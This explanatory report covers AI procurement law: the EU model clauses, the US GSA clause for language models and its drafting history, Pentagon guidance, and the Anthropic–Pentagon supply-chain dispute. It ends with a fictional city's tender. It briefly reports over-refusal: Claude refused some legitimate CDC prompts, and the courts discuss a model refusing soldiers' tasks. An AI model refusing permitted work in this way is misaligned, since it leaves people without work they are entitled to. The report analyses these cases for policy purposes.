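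A performance requirement mostly avoids this problem. If a town requires a transcription tool to stay under a 10% word error rate on the town's own recordings, every bidder takes the same test and nobody needs to compare certificates. The requirement is also clearly linked to the contract. The town must make sure that the recordings resemble its real meetings and don't favour one supplier's product.

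### The blank annexes

Sanchez-Graells mainly objects that the model clauses leave the difficult part to the buyer. He calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". The article refers to two annexes. One contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. The other names some types of attack to guard against, such as tampering with training data, but leaves the measures to the parties. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are blank.

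Filling in the clauses takes technical skill, because a buyer has to choose a measure of accuracy, find suitable test data, and know what level of accuracy is achievable. Sanchez-Graells made a similar complaint about the EU's digital laws in general, whose open-ended standards require "advanced technical capabilities" to put into practice. He argues that the few public bodies with those capabilities could have written similar clauses themselves, so the model clauses are least useful to the buyers who need the most help.

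He expects other buyers to cite whatever standard exists, negotiate the annexes with the supplier, or ask bidders to propose their own accuracy levels. In each case, someone other than the buyer sets the terms. He also worries that a town attaching 20 pages of official-looking clauses may believe it has dealt with the risks.

The drafters' defence is that they never offered a finished contract. Sanchez-Graells quotes the Commission's warning, issued with the 2023 version, that buyers would need to adapt the clauses to each contract. A stronger form of this defence is that no single accuracy level would suit every system. An accuracy level that suited a chatbot about bin collections would be dangerous for decisions on emergency housing, and holding the chatbot to the housing standard would be needlessly expensive. Karathanasis also thinks the flexibility helps buyers adapt the clauses to different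 purchases and finds the commentary helpful, but he acknowledges that public bodies may apply the clauses inconsistently.

This explains why the annex contains no universal number, but not why it contains no examples. The Commission could publish completed annexes for a few common purchases, such as a residents' chatbot or a transcription tool, each with a suggested measure, a test method and a range of plausible targets. Sanchez-Graells calls for such a library, and also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. The library would be much cheaper and wouldn't require a new law.

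His objection is strongest on performance, where a blank annex leaves a town with almost nothing to enforce. But even a town with no AI specialist can use the rights to its own data, the duty to keep logs and the right to an audit almost as they stand. In 2023 he criticised the form for relying on future standards, and gave the clause on logs as an example. The 2025 version of that clause instead requires records that suit the system's purpose, which is still vague but doesn't depend on unfinished standards.

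### Use in real tenders

It is unclear how many public bodies have used the clauses in contracts. The Commission released the 2023 version for pilot use, and it is available in all EU languages, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI*. The translations make the clauses easier for small towns to use, but they are not evidence that any have done so.

In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lawyer Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for contracts between private companies. This is Wall's opinion and is not based on a count of contracts. The official commentary, as quoted by datenrecht.ch, however, advises organisations outside the public sector against adopting the whole set, though it says parts of it could suit them.

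There is no good evidence yet on outcomes, such as whether systems bought under the clauses make fewer mistakes or whether buyers get faults repaired sooner. Researchers could start with public tender documents, which EU buyers must make available online for larger contracts. They could count how often the clauses appear and, more importantly, how often the accuracy annex contains a number. This would not require testing any AI systems. If most annexes were blank, Sanchez-Graells would be right about how the clauses work in practice.

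## The US government's contract clause for language models

The US government's clause for LLMs, numbered 552.239-7001, has been compulsory in many federal purchases since 19 October 2026, unlike the EU's optional clauses. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The clause gives agencies strong rights over their data and lets them test the live product, but it requires only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy.

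### Three White House memoranda

The policy behind the clause comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's memoranda bind federal agencies, not companies, so they affect a supplier only when an agency puts their requirements in a contract.

The Biden administration issued memo M-24-18 in autumn 2024. It required contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety to let agencies test and monitor the system and to make suppliers report serious incidents. Agencies also had to control what suppliers did with their data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

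The Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-22 in April 2025 but kept much of it. Contracts must ban suppliers from training commercial or public AI models on an agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly agrees. They must also specify who owns the data and any custom work, let the agency move to another supplier, and provide for continued testing. M-25-22 adds a preference for American AI.

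M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It carries out "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's two principles. LLMs bought by the government "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts, and they must be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgements or can easily see them.

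Under M-26-04, agencies have to write these principles into their LLM contracts and collect enough documents to judge whether a model complies. The minimum is an acceptable-use policy, a model card or something similar, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can roughly check truthfulness against known facts, but neutrality is harder to check because people disagree about which statements are ideological.

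### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. It applied to every contract for AI "capabilities" and prohibited foreign AI, including any component that a non-American entity had developed or controlled. The main contractor was responsible for the compliance of every company whose AI it used. The draft also required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", the issue behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA dropped this requirement in June.

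Suppliers protested, and GSA published a second version on 17 June, with public comments open until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). This version covered only contracts in which an LLM would process government data, and it replaced the ban on foreign AI with criteria. But it also required contractors to pass the terms down the whole supply chain, including to companies that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

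The June version also changed the terms on truth and neutrality. GSA removed the reference to DEI, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA also made the basic duty stricter. Contractors now had to ensure that their AI was truthful, whereas the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Suppliers did gain protection for trade secrets, a cap on some costs, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

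GSA received more than 75 comments. Many suppliers objected to taking responsibility for a model they hadn't made. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made this argument in the most detail, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Its members are companies that sell to the federal government, and most of them use or adapt an LLM they didn't build. The June draft required 30 days' notice of any planned change to the model, but a contractor may first hear of a change when the model's maker publishes release notes. The draft also required contractors to pass the government's terms on to the maker or get a signed statement that the maker complied. The Coalition replied that large model companies sell on fixed terms and don't sign such statements for individual customers.

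Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms, called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for another firm's model, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The objection is partly right. A contractor can't stop another company's model from hallucinating, so a duty to guarantee that the model's answers are true would punish the contractor for something it can't control. But the contractor chose the model, and it can test the finished chatbot and report what it finds. If the contractor has no duty to test and report, probably nobody does, because the agency often has no contract with the model's maker.

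The association also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the main model companies itself and publish a list of those that accept. This would probably achieve more than hundreds of separate requests from small contractors. Under the October clause, contractors must still use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors themselves.

Anyone can download an open model, so its publisher may not know that a federal contractor is using it and may never receive government data. Such a publisher has no agreement to sign, so Nvidia warned that the June draft would exclude open models from federal contracts. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, also called the flow-down to these publishers unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to exempt publishers that don't host a service and to give small businesses more help.

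Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, was more concerned with records of how the government uses AI. If an agency's staff suddenly ask a chatbot thousands of questions about one country, the usage log could reveal what the agency is working on, even without the text of the questions. At a listening session in July, she proposed defining these records by whether they are tied to government use, whether they reveal how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from several records together. GSA adopted almost the same definition, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*.

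The table compares the three versions. Its last column lists people or groups whose requests match the October wording, though others may have made the same requests.

| Subject | March | June | October | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI purchases | Contracts where an LLM processes government data | Purchases of LLM products; contractors' internal tools excluded | Coalition for Common Sense |
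| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" | Supplier must ensure truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" | Coalition for Common Sense |
| Neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | Requirement removed; government may still test for ideological content | Civil liberties groups, Coalition for Common Sense |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Risk-based criteria | Some open models exempt from flow-down | BSA, a software industry association |
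| Other companies bound | Contractor answers for all of them | Flow-down to four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data | Nvidia |
| Notice of breaches | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours | Coalition for Common Sense |
| Cost of removing a failed system | No cap | Cap left blank | At most 25% of the order | Coalition for Common Sense |
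| Records of government use | Mentioned but not defined | Mentioned but not defined | Defined | Tillipman |

GSA did not accept every supplier request. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked it to exclude AI features inside ordinary commercial software, but the October clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI. GSA also strengthened the government's right to suspend a system. Before June, the government could suspend use until the supplier had dealt with the performance issues. It can now suspend use "at any time", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

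Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles". She thinks the changes show that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop the subject entirely because the executive order still binds it. Contractors must still provide documents about the principles if the government asks.

### What the final clause requires

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent rule. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

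The clause covers purchases of LLMs, chatbots, AI agents, and document tools in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause does not apply to a contract if the supplier uses an LLM only in its internal systems. A translation service built on an LLM would normally be covered. A plain speech-to-text program might not be, because it may contain no LLM, although its mistakes can do as much harm.

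Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting supplier terms, including the standard terms users accept by clicking a button. This is valuable for cheap software, which usually comes with terms the supplier won't negotiate.

The ban on training with government data dates from the March draft, which prohibited suppliers from using the data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model, or for advertising or sales. Government data includes both the users' questions and the chatbot's answers. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the data, any backups and any model it has fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion. Suppliers had complained that they can't purge every copy immediately and that cloud backups expire on their own schedule, but the final clause still covers backups.

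The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, even if it is still investigating. An example would be an engineer finding that residents' questions have ended up in a training dataset. Limiting the requirement to material violations is an improvement on the June draft, which required suppliers to report any known breach and would have sent contracting officers far too many reports of trivial ones.

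Under a second deadline, the supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias, or makes its answers less accurate. It must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any harm it found.

The government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. It can test the product as its staff actually use it, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is better than testing a demonstration version, because the supplier's instructions to the model and links to agency documents can change the answers a lot.

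For AI agents, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps, such as which sources the system retrieved and which model it used. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the clause describes such a summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An auditor could learn from it that a chatbot had read an outdated benefits page, but not why it had misread a current one.

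The flow-down requirement applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. The clause treats a company as a subcontractor only if the company handles that data. This follows Nvidia's argument that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

The clause distinguishes fully open models, whose publishers release the architecture, weights, code and training data, from open-weight models, whose publishers release only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Contractors don't have to pass the terms on foreign ownership and control down to publishers of fully open models or open-source components, but they do have to pass them down to publishers of open-weight models. This distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data. But most well-known open models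 are released without their training data, so they don't qualify for the exception. It is unclear how a contractor could pass terms down to a publisher it has no dealings with. The lack of an exception for open-weight models probably matters most when the publisher also hosts the model and so receives government data.

Some towns could benefit from the clause, because state and local governments can order IT through GSA's main set of contracts and the March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include them. A town that buys a chatbot this way should check whether the contract contains the clause and whether the clause protects the town's data too. Other towns can copy the terms, but suppliers may not accept them from a buyer without GSA's bargaining power, as Zava warns private companies.

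### When a model update makes answers worse

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a chatbot from a fictional contractor, Harbor Assist, for $400,000 a year. The chatbot runs on another company's LLM and answers 500 questions a day. At first, 94% of its answers are correct. On 1 March that company changes the LLM without renaming it, and accuracy falls to 88%.

Harbor discovers this in its monthly test on 22 March. The seven-day deadline runs from when the supplier identifies the change, so Harbor has until 29 March to tell the agency. By then the chatbot has run on the new version for 28 days and given about 840 more wrong answers than it would have otherwise (500 × 0.06 × 28). If Harbor tested only every three months, it might not notice until late May and would still meet the deadline, so the rule gives suppliers no reason to look for problems.

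The agency can solve this by testing the chatbot itself. If it ran its own questions every week, it would find the problem by 8 March, after about 210 extra wrong answers. The test has to be large enough to tell a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. If accuracy is p₁ before the update and p₂ after it, measured on n separate questions each time, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

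With 100 questions, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a six-point fall could well be due to chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is about two points, so a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Reusing the same questions usually makes the comparison even more precise.

Harbor might argue that a six-point drop is not "material". The agency can prevent this dispute by defining the term in its order, for example as a drop of three points or more on the agency's own test.

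The agency can suspend the chatbot as soon as it sees the results, though people who relied on it will need another way to get answers. Getting money back is harder. If Harbor set the chatbot up carefully and reported the problem on time, it has arguably made reasonable efforts, and poor accuracy alone may not be a breach. If the agency ends the contract because of a breach, Harbor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order, or $100,000. The agency would be in a much stronger position if the specification set a minimum accuracy.

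The agency gets more warning of a planned replacement. The supplier must make reasonable efforts to let it try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement of the old model, the supplier must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the new model. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A contractor that passed on the notice on 7 October, the last day allowed, would have left its agency 54 days, which is enough for a test if the agency already has its questions ready.

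### Testing "reasonable efforts"

The final clause requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the LLM so that it answers factual questions and prioritises "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The softer wording came from the supplier side, where the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had pointed out that no LLM can guarantee that every answer will be true.

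The contractor's duty is to try, so a low test score doesn't prove a breach. A fairer test would compare what the contractor delivered with what it could have delivered with little effort. For example, an agency could run the same 400 questions through the chatbot as supplied and through a version connected to the agency's current rules. If the connection cuts wrong answers from 12% to 5% and takes two days to set up, a contractor that left it out has made little effort. Records showing whether the contractor tested the last update and fixed errors that users had reported also matter.

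The duty to acknowledge uncertainty needs its own scoring, because an ordinary accuracy score rewards guessing. A simple alternative is

S = C − kW

where C is the percentage of answers that are correct, W is the percentage that are wrong, and k is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one. Suppose one chatbot answers everything and gets 90% right and 10% wrong. Another gets 84% right and 2% wrong, and refers the user to staff for the other 14%. The first has the higher accuracy. But with k = 3, it scores 60 and the second scores 78. For questions about benefits, where a wrong answer can cost someone a month's income, the second is probably the better product.

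The test should therefore include questions that have no reliable answer, such as the date of a payment that Congress hasn't approved yet, and questions on which official sources conflict. A good chatbot would explain the gap or the conflict. Agencies should also include clumsily worded questions, like those New York's chatbot answered incorrectly, and questions in languages other than English.

Most of this work doesn't require AI specialists. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to write a question and check the official answer, 400 questions take about 67 hours. Marking the replies at two minutes each takes another 13. A large agency can spare two weeks of a caseworker's time, though it may also need a statistician for a day or so to check the design. A small agency might struggle, and a town ordering through GSA almost certainly would. GSA could help by writing shared tests for common uses,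 such as translating official letters, and running them on the products it lists. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but a general test can't show how an agency's chatbot handles that agency's rules.

The March draft did not require the government to disclose its tests to suppliers. Secrecy keeps suppliers from tuning their products to the questions, but it is riskier when the tests look for "unsolicited ideological content". The meaning of that phrase is unclear even to Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that officials could use it to reject any content they decide is ideological. If the test is secret and the government can suspend a product at any time, a supplier may not be able to tell an honest finding of bias from a politically motivated one. Agencies could reduce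 that risk by publishing how they score answers while keeping the questions private.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the final wording leaves an official some room to pressure a supplier, but less than the earlier drafts did. That seems right, because a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy is harder to use against a particular political view than a ban on "ideological dogmas" would have been.

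### The Pentagon's guidance on truth and neutrality

The Pentagon has kept the language that GSA mostly removed. On 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent guidance on the "unbiased AI principles" to the Army, Navy, Air Force and other parts of the department. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks.

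Harper describes three templates that come with the memo. The office that needs the LLM uses the first to record which documents it will require from suppliers. The second is tender text listing what bidders must submit, and the third is contract language for enforcing the principles. This order is sensible for any purchase because bidders learn what evidence they need before they name a price.

The guidance also allows for differences in how much suppliers know about a model. The Pentagon must get enough information to decide whether an LLM complies, but it expects more from a company close to the original developer than from one that resells the model inside another product. GSA's commenters had asked for much the same allowance. This allowance means the Pentagon may know least about products that have passed through the most companies, even though each of those companies could have changed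 how the model behaves.

A contractor that sells the same chatbot to a civilian agency and to the Air Force could now face two standards. GSA's clause requires reasonable efforts towards factual answers, while the executive order that the Pentagon is enforcing says without qualification that models "shall be truthful". Civilian agencies must also follow M-26-04, so some may add stricter terms to orders placed under GSA's contracts, and GSA's softer wording may therefore protect suppliers less than they hope.

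It is too early to tell whether GSA's clause has made any LLM more accurate or any agency's data safer. In early December 2026, the oldest contracts with the final wording are about ten weeks old, and GSA had scheduled the clause to enter its main set of contracts only on 6 November. Auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could start with how agencies use the clause, checking how many have run their own tests, how many seven-day notices have arrived, and how long each fault existed before the supplier noticed it. If agencies received hardly any notices after a year of frequent model updates, that would probably mean suppliers weren't looking for problems.

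## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In a dispute that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic would not let the US military use its LLM, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court has set aside the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

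### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always included the two limits, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed many of its other rules for military customers, who by January 2026 could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence.

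The dispute began during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The military version of Claude also lacked the commercial version's ability to intervene when it detects a harmful request.

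Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't ready for these uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

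The second argument matters most for an "any lawful use" term, because it allows anything the law has not yet forbidden. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records and read public social media posts. Its staff could never cross-check them for millions of people, but a team of AI agents might, and the term would allow this if no law forbids it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't keep a private veto over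 lawful operations once it is embedded in military systems.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave the best example on the government's side. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A military could reasonably refuse to work that way. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

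Suppliers' safeguards can also obstruct ordinary public work, so a buyer may have legitimate reasons to want fewer restrictions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US national public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

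Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations are dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation that day.

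Soon after the designation, one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rely on different laws. The older law covers the Pentagon's national security systems. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers all federal purchasing. Challenges under it go straight to the appeals court in Washington.

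| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
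| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| No hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Allowed, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| Designation now | Set aside | In force |

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the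 company. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with real fear of sabotage, since it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential and was still discussing work with the company on a newer model.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao applied the 2018 law, whose broader definition covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, they wrote, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

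The judges also answered the point about installed models. The Pentagon has to keep replacing its models with newer ones, they said, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. This is the strongest part of the security case, because a soldier whose software refuses a task is in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant well.

The same is true of every company that trains an LLM. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and Michael didn't explain in his memo why those tests would miss a problem. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor.

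Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms, because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also thinks the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set contract terms.

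Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but they disagreed about whether those arguments had caused the designation. The D.C. Circuit relied on the timeline, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, but throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and awarded it part of a $200 million contract (Lin's order describes an agreement worth up to that amount). The Pentagon acted only after the negotiations failed.

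Lin pointed out that Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The timeline can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position. The courts also used different tests. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

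The two courts also judged different measures. Lin's case included the government-wide ban on Claude, which, as she noted in March, would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using it to design a website (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). A refusal to accept military terms is a poor explanation for a ban that broad, but a better one for keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain, the only measure the D.C. Circuit had to review. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

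Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A buyer can therefore demand "any lawful use" and turn away a supplier that refuses. The courts disagree about whether it can also punish that supplier.

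On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

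### The same term in civilian contracts

GSA released its March draft three days after the designations. The draft's licence for "any lawful Government purpose" would have extended the Pentagon's position to chatbots and translation tools in benefit offices and tax departments.

The licence, which GSA dropped in June, doesn't appear to have returned in the October clause. That version does still override conflicting supplier terms.

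The difference could matter when a supplier's usage policy is stricter than the law. For example, a policy might bar anyone from using the supplier's chatbot to make final decisions on disability benefits, even though the law has no such rule. Under the March draft, an agency could have ignored the policy because the use was lawful. Under the October clause, the policy would probably still apply, because it doesn't obviously conflict with anything in the clause. No court has tested that reading, and an agency could still negotiate the policy away or choose another supplier.

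If a town has no AI specialists, its supplier's usage policy may contain the only limits on use written by someone with technical knowledge. A town that copied the March wording into its own contract would remove those limits, perhaps without knowing what they were. It would do better to read the policy and ask for an exception to any rule that blocks a use it needs.

### Who should set the limits

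Purchasing conditions can remove safeguards as easily as add them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. If the largest customers buy only from companies that set no limits on use, those companies grow and the others have a reason to drop their limits. It's unclear how far this has happened. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of its break with Anthropic, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though his company competes with OpenAI.

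Buying power and the freedom to change contracts without passing a law are as useful to a government that wants fewer restrictions as to one that wants more safety. Hegseth, for example, changed the terms of every future Pentagon AI contract with one memorandum. Scholars who favour governing through procurement, such as Ben Dor and Coglianese, have mostly imagined governments asking for more safety.

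Mulligan and Bamberger's call for published reasons and public participation applies especially here, because whether an LLM may select human targets is a bigger policy question than most of those they had in mind. Congress would have had to debate a law on it in public and vote, but the Pentagon and Anthropic traded drafts by email for three months.

Thayer argues that Pentagon officials answer to the President and, through the President, to voters, while Anthropic answers to neither. This is a good argument against letting a company decide, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to a cabinet secretary, because Congress is also elected and the next secretary can withdraw a memo without anyone's approval.

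Anthropic's limits would also have been weak protection for the public. They covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could have used another company's model for the same task. An American under surveillance probably could not have enforced them, and Anthropic could have dropped them in a later contract. A law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance would apply to every model, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would automatically include that law's limits.

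By late July, a defence spending bill in Congress included language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The change would protect suppliers that refuse terms, but it would not alter the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

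## A worked tender for a public body without AI specialists

Most towns buy finished AI products from smaller firms rather than negotiating terms with a company like Anthropic. Their staff might include a purchasing officer and a part-time lawyer but nobody who has tested an AI system. Larkford is a fictional city of this kind, and the prices, thresholds and test results in this example are also fictional. It has 40,000 residents, who mostly speak English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

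Larkford wants a chatbot for its website, at about $30,000 a year, and a tool that transcribes council meetings and public hearings, at about $12,000. It divides the tender into two lots, which suppliers can bid for separately, so that a firm that makes only transcription software can compete.

### Uses and bidders

The department heads write the first page, because they know what residents ask. The chatbot must answer questions about rubbish collection, permits, local taxes and housing help in all three languages, using only the city's published pages. If those pages contain no answer or contradict each other, it must refer the resident to the right office. It must not tell people whether they qualify for help, give legal advice or ask about immigration status.

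Staff may use the transcription tool only in public meetings, not in closed sessions or disciplinary interviews, and a clerk must correct each transcript before it becomes the official record. Larkford repeats these rules in its staff policy because they bind the city's own employees. The contract bans the supplier from training models on residents' questions or recordings.

Under Larkford's selection criteria, a bidder needs only liability insurance, two customers the city can telephone, and a completed GovAI FactSheet, which the city will attach to the contract. Larkford accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the product, or equivalent evidence, but requires neither. The calls may well be the most useful check. The purchasing officer asks each customer how many wrong answers they have found, how quickly the supplier fixed them, and what happened after the last update.

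### From a principle to a test

Tenders often require an AI system to be "transparent" or "user-friendly", but a supplier can agree to both without changing anything. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* proposes a way to write more specific requirements. It sorts the ways people interact with an AI system into five dimensions. For each one, the buyer turns an ethical principle into a requirement about that interaction, then writes it as a clause. The clause can be a mandatory requirement, a scored criterion or a condition for acceptance.

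The table applies the five dimensions to Larkford's purchases.

| Dimension | Vague requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
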